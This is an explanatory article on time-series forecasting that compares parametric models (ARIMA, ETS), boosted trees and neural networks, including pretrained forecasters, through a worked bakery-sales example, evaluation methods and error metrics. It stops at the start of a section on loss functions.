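# Neural networks, parametric models and decision trees for forecasting: when non-parametric methods are preferred

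## The forecasting problem and the three families of model

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive points in time, such as the loaves a bakery sells each day or the electricity a city uses each hour. Forecasting means estimating its future values. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches, and it usually depends on what the forecast is for. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses a horizon of 30 days for daily retail sales and 168 hours, or one week, for hourly energy demand.

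Forecasters often have information beyond the series' own past, and they call these other inputs covariates. A bakery knows next month's public holidays and its own planned discounts, so it can give a model the future values of those covariates. It knows how many people walked in last week but not how many will next week, so the model can use only past values of that covariate. Some covariates, such as the shop's location, never change.

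A point forecast gives one number for each future step, usually the mean or median of the possible outcomes. A probabilistic forecast describes the range of outcomes, usually with quantiles. If the 0.9 quantile for Saturday is 130 loaves, sales should be at or below 130 on nine out of ten such Saturdays. A baker who loses more from turning away a customer than from a stale loaf will want that quantile rather than the average.

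Forecasters choose among three families of model: parametric time-series models, tree ensembles and neural networks. People choose the form of a parametric model in advance and use the data only to estimate a few numbers. Tree ensembles and neural networks learn most of their form from the data. The practical questions are when learning the form works better than choosing it in advance and, in those cases, when networks work better than trees.

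### One bakery, three models

Suppose the bakery wants daily loaf sales for the next 30 days and has two years of records.

A parametric model starts from a formula. Exponential smoothing (ETS) assumes that sales consist of a level, a trend and a weekly pattern, and updates all three after each new day, giving less weight to older days. ARIMA, the other standard choice, forecasts from a linear combination of past values and past errors. If needed, the forecaster first differences the data, replacing each day's sales with the change from the day before. Either model has perhaps a dozen numbers to estimate, and two years of daily sales are plenty for that.

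A decision tree sorts past days into groups by yes-or-no questions (is it a Saturday? did sales on the same weekday last week exceed 120?) and forecasts a new day's sales as the average of the group it falls into. A single tree gives crude forecasts, so boosted trees add many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of those before it. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are the usual software. The forecaster must first arrange the series in a table with one row per day and columns for past sales, price and holidays. The splits can pick up a pattern in the records, such as discounts working better at weekends, without the forecaster having to specify it.

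A neural network passes the same inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The bakery could train a network on its own sales or use a pretrained forecasting model such as Amazon's Chronos or Google's TimesFM. These are large networks that their developers trained once on many series, and users can apply them to new series without further training. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe this as a change in the order of operations. Forecasters used to estimate a model on each data set and re-estimate it as new data arrived, but a pretrained model is already estimated and takes the bakery's sales history as an input.

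### What "non-parametric" means

Trees and networks are non-parametric models, a confusing name for things that may have millions of parameters. The term is about growth. A parametric model keeps the same small set of parameters however much data the forecaster collects, so if the true pattern lies outside its formula, ten more years of sales will not bring the model to it. A non-parametric model can become more flexible as the data accumulate. With trees this is easy to picture, since more days support more splits. (Whether a model also assumes a particular distribution for the outcomes is a separate matter.)

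A neural network with seven inputs, the last seven days' sales, and a single hidden layer of two units has 19 parameters. If it always stays that size, it is a nonlinear regression, as parametric as exponential smoothing. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (2019) acknowledges this view but treats the network as one of a sequence of ever larger networks, an approach statisticians call sieve estimation. Brown (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data*, gives the definition for time series: the classes of allowed functions are nested, they grow with the sample size so that they approximate the unknown function increasingly well, and they grow slowly enough that the estimates still converge. A forecaster might use two hidden units with a hundred observations and twenty units, or 181 parameters, with ten thousand.

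Any trained network has a finite number of parameters, and "non-parametric" describes the rule for how its size depends on the data. Few practitioners use an explicit growth formula. Most try several sizes and keep the one that forecasts best on held-out data, which has much the same effect.

Counting parameters is a poor way to tell the families apart. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) surveys forecasting networks with between about 400 and about 200 million parameters. The smallest, TimeBase, forecasts 720 hours from the previous 720 with 396 parameters, by folding the history into days and applying the same weights to every hour of the day. An ordinary linear map from 720 inputs to 720 outputs needs 519,120. The survey shows that TimeBase is itself a restricted linear map, so most of its form is fixed in advance and it is closer to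 ARIMA than to a large network. Parametric models can also have many parameters. A vector autoregression, which forecasts several series from one another's past values, needs a coefficient for every pair of series at every lag, so twenty shops and seven days of history require 2,800.

Pretrained networks are the hardest to classify as parametric or non-parametric. The number of weights is fixed before the model is given the bakery's data and does not grow with it, so on a strict reading the model is parametric. Yet Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, proved that a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind language models and many pretrained forecasters, can carry out non-parametric regression without changing its weights. Given example inputs and outcomes as context, the network's layers approximate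 a local polynomial estimator, a classical method that fits a small curve to the examples nearest the point in question. As examples are added, the transformer's error falls as fast as any method can guarantee, and the number of parameters it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

The proof assumes independent examples, but a sales history is a single path in which each day depends on the days before. Chen and Wang warn that theories of learning from context need extra justification in that setting. Still, the result shows that a model with fixed weights can implement a procedure that fits in more detail as the context lengthens.

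The word "parametric" adds to the confusion because it can also describe where a model stores what it learned. *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies Chronos and TimesFM as "parametric pretraining" because they store what they learned from their training corpus in their weights, whereas some other systems search a store of past examples while forecasting. For the purpose of choosing a model, pretrained networks belong with the other neural networks because their form was learned from data, although mostly other people's data.

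### Local and global models

A bakery chain with 500 shops and 40 products has 20,000 sales series. Its forecasters can fit a separate model to each series (local models) or one model to all of them (a global model). Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) stress in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that the difference lies in how the parameters are estimated. A global model can still forecast each shop's sales from that shop's history alone, with no assumption that sales in different shops move together.

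The distinction between local and global models matters because one series rarely holds much data. Januschowski and colleagues argue that only models with few parameters can be fitted reliably to a single series, whereas a network with millions of parameters can be trained successfully on a large enough set of related ones. They link the earlier, mixed record of neural networks in forecasting to the habit of fitting a separate network to each series. Since they wrote in 2022, pretrained models have taken the global approach nearly to its limit, because their training data may not include the user's series at all.

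*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) shows that local and global methods can produce the same forecasts, but that global methods can safely be more complex. If the chain fits an exponential smoothing model with 12 parameters to each of its 20,000 series, it estimates 240,000 parameters in total. One global model with 50,000 parameters is far more complex than any single smoothing model, but has about a fifth as many parameters as all of them combined. In the paper's experiments, even global linear models matched or beat the best local models of the time with far fewer parameters, though deep networks did better still.

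A study that compares local ARIMA with boosted trees trained on every series at once changes both the model family and the sharing of data across series. If the trees forecast better, data sharing may explain some or most of the improvement. Including a global linear model would help separate the two effects, but many studies leave it out.

Januschowski and colleagues wanted the local and global labels to replace an older split between "statistical" and "machine learning" methods, which they called "probably of a tribal nature". That split doesn't separate linear from nonlinear methods, since exponential smoothing with a damped trend is nonlinear and some machine learning methods are linear.

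### Testing a forecast

Forecasters cannot score a forecast until they know the outcome, so they test models on past data. They pick a date, called the forecast origin, fit the model only on data from before it, and compare the model's forecasts with what happened afterward. Shuffling the days at random, as people often do with other kinds of data, would put days from after the origin into the training set. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model before the test. Pretrained models carry a further risk of leakage because their training corpus may already contain the outcomes of a public test.

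Testing from a single origin can mislead. If the bakery tests only from 1 December, the result depends heavily on how each model handles Christmas. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, points out that one outlier or sudden shift in level can put a poor model ahead of a better one. The remedy is to use a rolling origin, forecasting from 1 October, then 1 November, then 1 December, each time with only the data before that date, and to average the errors. The fev-bench tasks use up to 20 origins when a data set has fewer than ten series and just one when it has more than 2,000, where averaging over many series provides some of the same stability.

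Every test also needs a simple baseline, usually seasonal naive, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season, so next Saturday's forecast is last Saturday's sales. It has no parameters to estimate. For series without a season, the equivalent is plain naive, which repeats the latest value and can be very hard to beat. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) simulated a random walk, a series in which each value equals the one before plus unpredictable noise. The naive forecast had a root mean squared error of 0.96, against 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest (an ensemble that averages many trees). Naive is the best possible forecast for such a series. Comparing only the other three models would not have shown that they all did worse than repeating the latest value.

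### Measuring the error

An average error of three loaves is good for a large shop and terrible for a kiosk. Percentage errors remove the scale but break down when actual sales are zero, since they divide by sales. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, to avoid both problems:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean absolute error of the model in the test}}{\text{mean absolute error of a naive forecast on the training data}}$$

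If the naive forecast misses by 4 loaves on average in training and the model misses by 3 in the test, MASE is 3/4 = 0.75. Lower is better. A value above 1 does not prove that the model is worse than the naive forecast, because the two errors come from different periods and often from different horizons. In Hyndman and Koehler's version, the denominator is a one-day-ahead error, while the bakery forecasts up to 30 days ahead. Shchur and colleagues scale by the seasonal naive error instead, so MASE values from different papers may not be comparable.

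Absolute errors are misleading for intermittent demand, where many values are zero. Suppose a speciality cake sells one unit on three days in ten and none on the rest. Forecasting zero every day gives a mean absolute error of 0.30, while forecasting the true average of 0.3 gives 0.42. The useless zero forecast scores better because the median minimises absolute error, and the median here is zero, as *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) explains. On mean squared error, the average scores better, at 0.21 against 0.30 for the zero forecast. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) therefore uses squared errors. It is the square root of the model's mean squared error in the test period divided by the naive forecast's mean squared error in training. According to *On Forecast Stability* (2023), the M5 forecasting competition used a version of RMSSE because its sales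 data were intermittent.

The standard measure for quantile forecasts is pinball loss, which penalizes forecasts that are too low and too high at different rates. At the 0.9 quantile, the penalty for a forecast that is ten loaves too low is nine times the penalty for one that is ten too high. The average loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true quantile. Shchur and colleagues divide the loss by the same seasonal naive error they use in MASE, so that series with large and small values count equally.

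A skill score compares a model with a baseline on the same test. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) defines it as the model's improvement over a reference forecast, as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. For an error measure whose perfect value is zero, the score is the percentage by which the model reduces the baseline's error. If seasonal naive misses by 5 loaves on average in the bakery's test and the model by 3, the skill score is 40%, although the MASE was 0.75.

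Shchur and colleagues combine results across many tasks by taking the geometric mean of the error ratios, so that halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. *$t_0$* (2026) introduced a pretrained model with 102 million parameters and used this score to test it with and without covariates. Supplying covariates raised the model's skill by 6.3 points on the fev-bench tasks where the covariates' future values are known, and by 2.7 points where only their past values are known.

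## How each family turns past values into a forecast

Models in all three families forecast future values from past values and sometimes covariates. A made-up series without noise makes it easy to see how each family does this. A new shop sells 10 loaves on its first day, 20 on its second, and so on up to 100 on its tenth. Several well-regarded models would not forecast 110 loaves for the eleventh day, although most people would.

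### Parametric models

AR(1), one of the simplest ARIMA models, forecasts each value from the one before:

$$y_{t+1} = c + \phi\, y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $y_t$ is sales on day $t$, $\varepsilon$ is noise that no model can forecast, and $c$ and $\phi$ are the two numbers to estimate. Estimating them amounts to plotting each day's sales against the previous day's and drawing the straight line that fits best. For the new shop the line runs through the points (10, 20), (20, 30) and so on, so $c = 10$ and $\phi = 1$, and the forecast is 10 + 100 = 110. To look further ahead, the model uses its own forecast as the next input, which gives 120 and then 130.

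In an established shop, $\phi$ is usually below 1. With $c = 20$ and $\phi = 0.8$, sales stay around 100 loaves a day. After an exceptional day of 150 loaves, the forecasts for the next three days are 140, 132 and 125.6, gradually returning towards the usual level.

A fuller ARIMA model requires the forecaster to choose the number of past values ($p$), the number of times to difference ($d$) and the number of past errors ($q$). *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) automates these choices. According to the textbook section *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R*, the algorithm first sets $d$ to zero, one or two using repeated KPSS tests, which check whether the series keeps returning to a stable level. It then looks for the $p$ and $q$ with the lowest AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. The search tries only some combinations. It starts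 from a few simple models, moves to the best one and tries its neighbours until none of them improves the score.

Exponential smoothing starts from a weighted average of the past:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \alpha \sum_{k \ge 0} (1-\alpha)^k\, y_{t-k}$$

Here $k$ counts the days back from the latest one, and the parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.2 the weights on the last three days are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, so the forecast has a long memory; at 0.8 they are 0.8, 0.16 and 0.032, as Hyndman, in *Exponentially weighted forecasts*, tabulates. The same model has a more convenient form in which a level $\ell$ moves part of the way towards each new observation:

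$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

The forecast for every future day is the latest level, so it plots as a flat line. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* also lists an equivalent ARIMA model, which differences the series once and uses one past error.

Simple smoothing does badly on the new shop. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a starting level of 10, it forecasts about 90 loaves for day 11 and every day after. Even with $\alpha = 1$ it would forecast only 100, because a weighted average of past values cannot exceed the largest of them. Adding a slope, which the model updates in the same way as the level, fixes this. With a level of 100 and a slope of 10, the forecasts for the next three days are 110, 120 and 130. A parametric model can therefore follow a trend only if its formula includes one. A seasonal version adds one effect for each day of the week.

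Automatic ETS software fits the alternatives and compares them, again usually by AICc. Two kinds of error, three of trend (none, straight, or gradually flattening) and three of season (none, added, or multiplied) make 18 combinations. Short records limit the choice. The automatic ARIMA function in R Documentation's *ARIMA {fable}* needs two full seasons of data to try a seasonal model. The new shop has only ten days of sales, which is less than the two weeks needed to try a weekly pattern.

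### Trees

A tree learns from a table of past days. In each row, that day's sales are the target and the sales from earlier days are the lags. For the new shop, with the previous day's sales as the only lag, the table has nine rows: 10 → 20, 20 → 30, and so on to 90 → 100.

How the forecaster builds this table strongly affects accuracy. Elsayed, Thyssens and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, ran XGBoost on hourly electricity data with and without a window of past values in each row. The root mean squared error was 126 with the window and 524 without it, compared with 181 for ARIMA.

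Whether a tree can learn a seasonal pattern depends on which past values, or lags, it takes as inputs. Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, describe a quarterly series that runs 5, 5, 5, 10 every year. A tree with only the previous quarter as input gives the same forecast after every 5, so it cannot predict when the 10 will come. With the value from four quarters back, it forecasts the series perfectly. On 24,000 real quarterly series, using four lags instead of one cut their trees' average MASE from 1.582 to 1.344.

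The software grows the tree by trying every possible yes-or-no question and keeping the one that gives the smallest total squared error when each group's forecast is its average target. Before any split, the new shop's forecast is the overall average target, 60, and the squared errors add up to 6,000. The question "were yesterday's sales below 45?" puts the targets from 20 to 50 in one group, with an average of 35, and those from 60 to 100 in the other, with an average of 80. This reduces the total squared error to 1,500. The software then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a stopping rule, and the final groups are the leaves.

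Boosting builds the forecast in small steps. It might start by forecasting 60 for every day, then fit a tree to the errors, which average −25 in the low group and +20 in the high group. It adds only a fraction of that correction, say a tenth, so the forecasts become 57.5 and 62. The second tree fits the remaining errors, and after hundreds of trees the forecasts are close to the targets. A random forest instead grows many deep trees on random samples of the rows and averages their forecasts.

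### Trees beyond the range of the data

If the tree for the new shop keeps splitting, its last leaf holds the single row 90 → 100. Sales of 100 on day 10 fall into that leaf, so the forecast for day 11 is 100. Feeding that forecast back in gives 100 for day 12 and every later day. A single tree trained on this table cannot forecast more than 100, because it averages targets in the training data and the largest of those is 100. Often a tree does worse. Martínez and Frías ran one with default settings on the series 1, 2, …, 10. Those settings prevented splits of groups with fewer than 20 rows, so the tree had one leaf and forecast 7 at every step.

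Boosted trees forecast with a sum of corrections rather than a plain average, so they can predict values above any in the training data. If a price cut adds 20 loaves and a street festival adds 30, a boosted model can add both effects even if the two have never coincided. But every split lies between two values in the training data, so any input above the largest one follows the same path through every tree. In the new shop's table the largest input is 90, so the forecast is the same whether yesterday's sales were 90, 100 or 1,000.

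The problem is common in practice. *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) finds a clear upward trend in a retailer's total daily sales over 1,941 days and therefore warns against forecasting that total with trees.

The usual remedies change the target so that it stops growing. After differencing, every target for the new shop is 10, so the tree forecasts 10. Adding that to the last value, 100, gives 110, and repeating the step gives 120 and 130. Subtracting the average of the lags from the target also works. With three lags, the first row has lags 10, 20 and 30 and a target of 40, which is 20 above their average. The difference is 20 in every later row too. The last three days average 90, so the forecast is again 110. Dividing by the average suits series that grow by a constant percentage. On this series, a tree with one leaf would then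 forecast about 134 instead of 110, because the ratio of target to average was higher when sales were small.

Martínez and Frías compared these remedies on 23,000 yearly series, forecasting six years ahead. In about 76% of the series, the outcomes fell outside the historical range. The average MASE of a single tree was 7.902 on untransformed data, 4.651 or 4.563 with division, 4.020 with differencing and 3.387 with subtraction applied to both target and lags. With subtraction, the tree was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA (3.401) and automatic ETS (3.444), and a random forest with the same transformation reached 3.170. On the quarterly series, ETS and ARIMA were slightly more accurate than the forest. A single tree therefore handles trends poorly on untransformed data, but suitable data preparation largely corrects this.

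Other remedies add a parametric component. *Telescope* (2023) removes the trend, fits XGBoost to what remains, and forecasts the trend with another method. Model trees fit a small linear regression in each leaf instead of taking an average. For the new shop, that regression would be "yesterday plus 10", which gives a forecast of 110. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) uses boosted trees to produce the parameters of a forecasting model such as an autoregression. The trees' outputs are still constant beyond the range of the training data, but an autoregression with constant parameters can follow a trend upwards.

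### A small neural network

The simplest neural network for forecasting takes the same lags as a tree. With $p$ lags and one hidden layer of $m$ units, the forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+1} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j \max\Big(0,\; a_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p} v_{ji}\, y_{t+1-i}\Big)$$

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the lags, with its own weights $v_{ji}$, and adds a constant $a_j$. It then applies an activation function, here the common ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Training starts from random weights. Each step computes forecasts for a batch of rows and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and this is repeated many thousands of times.

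With a single lag, the forecast is a chain of straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches on. Many different chains can fit the same data. For the new shop, one family of networks that fits all nine rows perfectly is

$$\hat y_{t+1} = 10 + y_t + w \max(0,\; y_t - 90)$$

The last term is zero for every input in the table, so the training data do not determine $w$. But on day 11 the input is 100, so the forecast is $110 + 10w$.

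| Model for the new shop | Day 11 | Day 12 | Day 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) with $c=10$, $\phi=1$ | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, $\alpha=0.5$ | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Exponential smoothing with a slope | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Tree on the last value | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tree on the differences | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| ReLU network, $w=0$ | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| ReLU network, $w=-0.5$ | 105 | 107.5 | 108.8 |
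| ReLU network, $w=0.5$ | 115 | 137.5 | 171.3 |

All three networks extend a straight line beyond the data, but only one has the right slope. When the forecaster feeds each forecast back in as an input, a slope that is slightly too steep soon produces absurd forecasts.

Training favors some of these networks over others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that very wide two-layer ReLU networks become linear along any direction away from the origin, and in their experiments this happened almost immediately outside the training data. If the true relation is linear, the network learns the right slope as long as the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. The new shop's inputs are all positive, so they don't meet this condition, but subtracting their average would put inputs on both sides of zero and meet it. With several lags the condition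 is harder to meet, because the lags of a trending or seasonal series move together and many combinations never occur.

The behaviour also depends on the activation function. A tanh unit levels off at both ends, so a tanh network becomes flat far from the data, much like a tree. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides, even though GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is flat on one side and linear on the other.

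### Several steps ahead

The examples so far use the recursive strategy, which treats the forecast for day 11 as an observation when forecasting day 12. The direct strategy trains a separate model for each step, so a 30-day horizon needs 30 models. Elsayed and colleagues did this with XGBoost and noted that the model for each step cannot use the forecasts for the others. A tree still cannot extrapolate a trend under the direct strategy. For the new shop, a tree that forecasts two days ahead learns from the rows 10 → 30 to 80 → 100, so its forecast is at most 100.

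Covariates complicate the recursive strategy. To forecast day 12 from day 11, the model needs day 11's inputs. Holidays and planned prices are known in advance, but if the number of visitors is an input, the bakery must forecast that too. A direct model for day 12 can use the latest known visitor count instead.

Recursion also compounds errors in the estimates. In an AR(1) model, the weight of today's sales in the forecast ten days ahead is $\phi^{10}$, which is 0.11 if $\phi$ is 0.8. If the software estimates $\phi$ as 0.9 instead, the weight is 0.35, about three times too large. A direct model estimates the ten-day weight directly, but from a noisier relation. The standard advice in the review *Forecasting* (2020) is that recursion uses the data more efficiently when the model's form is right, and the direct strategy is safer when the form is wrong.

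Green, Day and colleagues (2025) showed in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that this advice has limits. A linear model with weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ on the last two values, applied twice, puts a weight of $b_1^2 + b_2$ on the latest value and $b_1 b_2$ on the one before. For any pair of weights that a direct two-step model might find, some $b_1$ and $b_2$ give the same pair, so both strategies can represent the same forecasts. With nonlinear models, recursion can express functions that a direct model of the same size cannot, and whether that helps depends on the data. They tested this on electricity transformer readings, using a two-step horizon and networks with 50 lags and two hidden units. Over 50 random starts, the recursive networks had lower errors on average, but their errors varied more from run to run. This is evidence against a general rule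 that recursion is more biased, but with such a short horizon and such small networks, it is weak evidence about 30-day forecasts.

ARIMA and ETS are recursive by design, while trees can forecast either recursively or directly, with a separate model for each future step. Neural networks can also forecast all the steps at once, with one output for each, so the steps share the same hidden layers. Many of the larger networks do this.

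### Recurrent networks, N-BEATS and transformers

The small network has a fixed window and treats its lags as unrelated columns. Larger designs use the order of the observations. A recurrent network reads the series one step at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates after each observation with the same weights. Simple exponential smoothing is a small case of this, with the level as its only state and $\alpha$ as its only weight. A full recurrent network may keep dozens of numbers and learns from the data what to store in them. DeepAR, Amazon's recurrent forecaster, also reads covariates at each step, forecasts recursively and returns a distribution for each future day.

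N-BEATS, which Oreshkin and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a long stack of small feed-forward blocks with no recurrence. Each block outputs a contribution to the forecast and a reconstruction of the part of its input it has accounted for. The first block's input is the window of past values, and each later block's input is the previous block's input minus its reconstruction. The final forecast is the sum of all the contributions. This resembles boosting, where each tree fits the error left by the earlier ones, except that training adjusts all the blocks together.

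Patch-based transformers cut the history into short patches, convert each one into a list of numbers, and combine them using attention. For each patch, the network computes how relevant every other patch is (in some designs, only the earlier ones) and takes an average weighted by relevance. An AR model gives last week's sales the same weight in every history, whereas attention computes the weights from the history itself, so last December can count heavily when the latest weeks resemble the start of a December. Patches also keep long histories manageable. With patches of 32 days, two years of daily sales become 23 items to compare instead of 730.

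### How pretraining removes the fitting step

A developer pretrains a forecasting model by cutting each of many series at some point and training the network to forecast the values after the cut from those before it. After training on enough series, the network has learned a general way to continue a series and can forecast a new one without further training.

Pretraining takes a lot of data. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Sen and Zhou, 2024) presented the first TimesFM, pretrained on 100 billion observations. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* (August 2026) describes its successor, which forecasts several series together in a single pass through the network. According to Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, this model splits the history into patches of 32 steps, and its training data include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023. Mistral's *Introducing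 Timestral* (2026) describes a family of four models, with 5 million to 209 million parameters, pretrained on synthetic (computer-generated) series.

Since the user fits nothing, the mix of patterns in pretraining largely determines how a pretrained model continues a trend. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained models on simple artificial series with 208 observations and a horizon of 48 steps. On straight lines, the error of Chronos-2, Amazon's 2025 model, was about 1% of the error from forecasting the historical average. On exponential growth it was 24%, and all three models underestimated the growth. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 (training it further on chosen data) on exponential series cut several of its error measures by more than half, so the weakness comes more from what the model learned than from its design.

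The same study found that skipping the fit can reduce accuracy. Water passing one gauge on the Delaware River reaches another, 100 miles downstream, about 14 hours later, so the upstream readings nearly determine the later downstream ones. Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear network of 840 parameters that they trained on the river data in a few minutes. Without the upstream readings, Chronos-2 had the lower error, with a MASE of 7.16 against 8.82. With them, DLinear's MASE fell to 6.69 and Chronos-2's only to 6.74. DLinear learned the delay between the two gauges during training, while Chronos-2 had to infer it from the context and mostly failed to.

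### What each family finds easy

Trees handle sudden changes well. If sales jump whenever the price drops below €2, one split captures the jump. A ReLU network must approximate it with a very steep ramp, which requires large weights that training reaches slowly. Trees capture interactions just as easily. If a discount works better on Saturdays, a tree needs only a split on the discount followed by a split on the weekday. In an ARIMA model with covariates, the forecaster must add the discount-times-Saturday term by hand, and with 12 covariates there are 66 such pairs to consider.

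*Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds some practical advantages of trees. Their splits depend only on the order of the values, so the inputs don't need rescaling, and the software handles missing values and long runs of zeros. Neural networks at the time needed careful scaling and tuning. On the M5 competition's retail sales data, changing only the type of distribution that the network DeepAR assumes for sales lowered its average quantile loss from 0.440 to 0.347. Pretrained models have since removed much of this work, because they rescale each series internally and come with their settings fixed.

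Trees need many leaves to approximate a smooth relation. To stay within 5 loaves of a straight line that climbs from 0 to 100, a tree needs ten leaves, each with enough days of data, while a linear model needs two parameters. A tree also ignores the order of its lags. Shuffling the columns of the table would leave its forecasts essentially unchanged, and learning a pattern at lag 7 does not help it recognize the same pattern at lag 8. A recurrent network or a patch-based transformer applies the same weights along the whole history, so what it learns from one stretch carries over to others and, in a global model, to other shops. Networks therefore suit smooth patterns that recur across many series, such as a gradual rise before Christmas that starts on a different day in each shop.

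Parametric models do best on a single series with a steady trend and a regular season, since their formulas already include terms for both. The bakery's weekly pattern takes seven seasonal effects, and two years of records contain more than 100 observations of each. If the season changes shape or a discount matters only on Saturdays, the formula can't represent this until the forecaster adds a term for it.

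## What each family assumes about the distribution of outcomes

A long-standing argument for neural networks is that they need no assumptions about how outcomes are distributed, while classical methods need data that follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the symmetric bell curve. If this is right, a bakery with lopsided sales should choose a network before running any tests.

### Where the claim comes from

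Hill and Remus (1992), in *Neural Networks in Forecasting and Decision Making*, set out to check enthusiasts' claim that neural networks can easily model any process, parametric or non-parametric. A 1994 review by Hill and co-authors, *Artificial neural network models for forecasting and decision making*, found networks about as accurate as statistical methods overall. Hill, O'Connor and Remus (1996), in *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, compared networks with six established methods on series from an earlier forecasting competition. The networks did significantly better on monthly and quarterly data, especially on series with sudden jumps. Zhao (2009), in *Neural Networks In Business Time Series Forecasting*, repeated the study and found the same pattern, but much smaller gains.

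Zhang, Patuwo and Hu (1998) reviewed the field in *Forecasting with artificial neural networks* and found both promise and "much uncertainty". Later papers, such as *Methods of Forecasting Based on Artificial Neural Networks*, cite their review for the point that networks learn from data and need few prior assumptions. Kourentzes and Crone (2010), in *Advances in forecasting with artificial neural networks*, similarly write that networks have an advantage because the forecaster does not have to know the laws behind the data or which kind of nonlinearity to expect. These claims concern the form of the relation between past and future, and they are largely right.

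Shachmurove's *Applying Artificial Neural Networks to Business, Economics and Finance*, a survey from the early 2000s, makes the stronger claim about distributions. It states that regression, time-series analysis and smoothing all "require assumptions about the form of population distribution", that regression assumes a normal population, and that networks do not necessarily need such assumptions. The accuracy studies of the 1990s can't settle whether this is right, because a network that handles jumps better has learned a better form for the average, which has no bearing on whether the errors around the average are Gaussian.

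### What a classical model needs, and for what

The AR(1) model forecasts tomorrow's sales as $c + \phi\, y_t$. Its textbook version assumes that expected sales are a linear function of today's sales and that the errors are independent and Gaussian, with the same variance every day.

The Gaussian assumption is about the errors, and Shachmurove's phrase about a normal population obscures this point. For example, a bakery that sells about 80 loaves on weekdays and 200 on Saturdays has sales with two separate peaks, but a regression with a Saturday effect fits them easily, and its errors may well be Gaussian.

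The point forecast depends mainly on the linear form. If the true relation is curved, the forecasts will be systematically wrong, and more data will not help. Least squares, the usual estimation method, picks the $c$ and $\phi$ that minimize the total squared error. It doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or have constant variance, though if the variance changes, volatile days influence the estimates more than they should. Correlated errors are more serious because they mean the model has missed a usable pattern in the data. According to OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, forecasts from a regression with correlated errors are still unbiased, but the prediction intervals are usually too wide. In an autoregression, correlated errors can also distort the estimate of $\phi$, because yesterday's error is part of today's input.

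The standard prediction interval needs all four assumptions. For a forecast $h$ days ahead, the 95% interval is

$$\hat y_{t+h} \pm 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{1+\phi^2+\phi^4+\dots+\phi^{2(h-1)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. In the established shop with $c = 20$ and $\phi = 0.8$, suppose $\sigma$ is 10 loaves. After a day of 150 loaves, the interval for the next day is 140 ± 19.6, and for the third day it is 125.6 ± 28.1. The number 1.96 comes from the Gaussian distribution, and the single $\sigma$ from constant variance. The sum under the root has no cross terms because the errors are independent, and the powers of $\phi$ come from the linear form. If only the Gaussian assumption fails, only the 1.96 is wrong.

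The assumption that ARIMA errors follow a bell curve is also easy to replace. *Prediction interval*, a set of online notes, describes the bootstrap method. The software adds an error drawn at random from the model's past errors to tomorrow's forecast, uses the result to forecast the next day, and repeats this to the end of the horizon. After a thousand such runs, the middle 95% of the simulated values for each day form the interval. If past errors were lopsided, the interval will be too. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) listed resampling and intervals based on past forecast errors as alternatives to the formula in the same year that Zhang, Patuwo and Hu published their review. ARIMA users have therefore had alternatives to the bell curve for as long as the argument against them has been popular. Chatfield also warned that intervals tend to be too narrow, whatever the shape of the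 errors, because models often forecast new data less accurately than they fit old data. This problem affects networks at least as much. Faraway and Chatfield's *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, which examined a single well-known series of airline passengers, found that networks that fit the past well could forecast poorly.

### The loss function and its target

Every model that learns from data minimizes some loss, a measure of how bad a forecast was. In all three families, the choice of loss determines which feature of the distribution the model forecasts.

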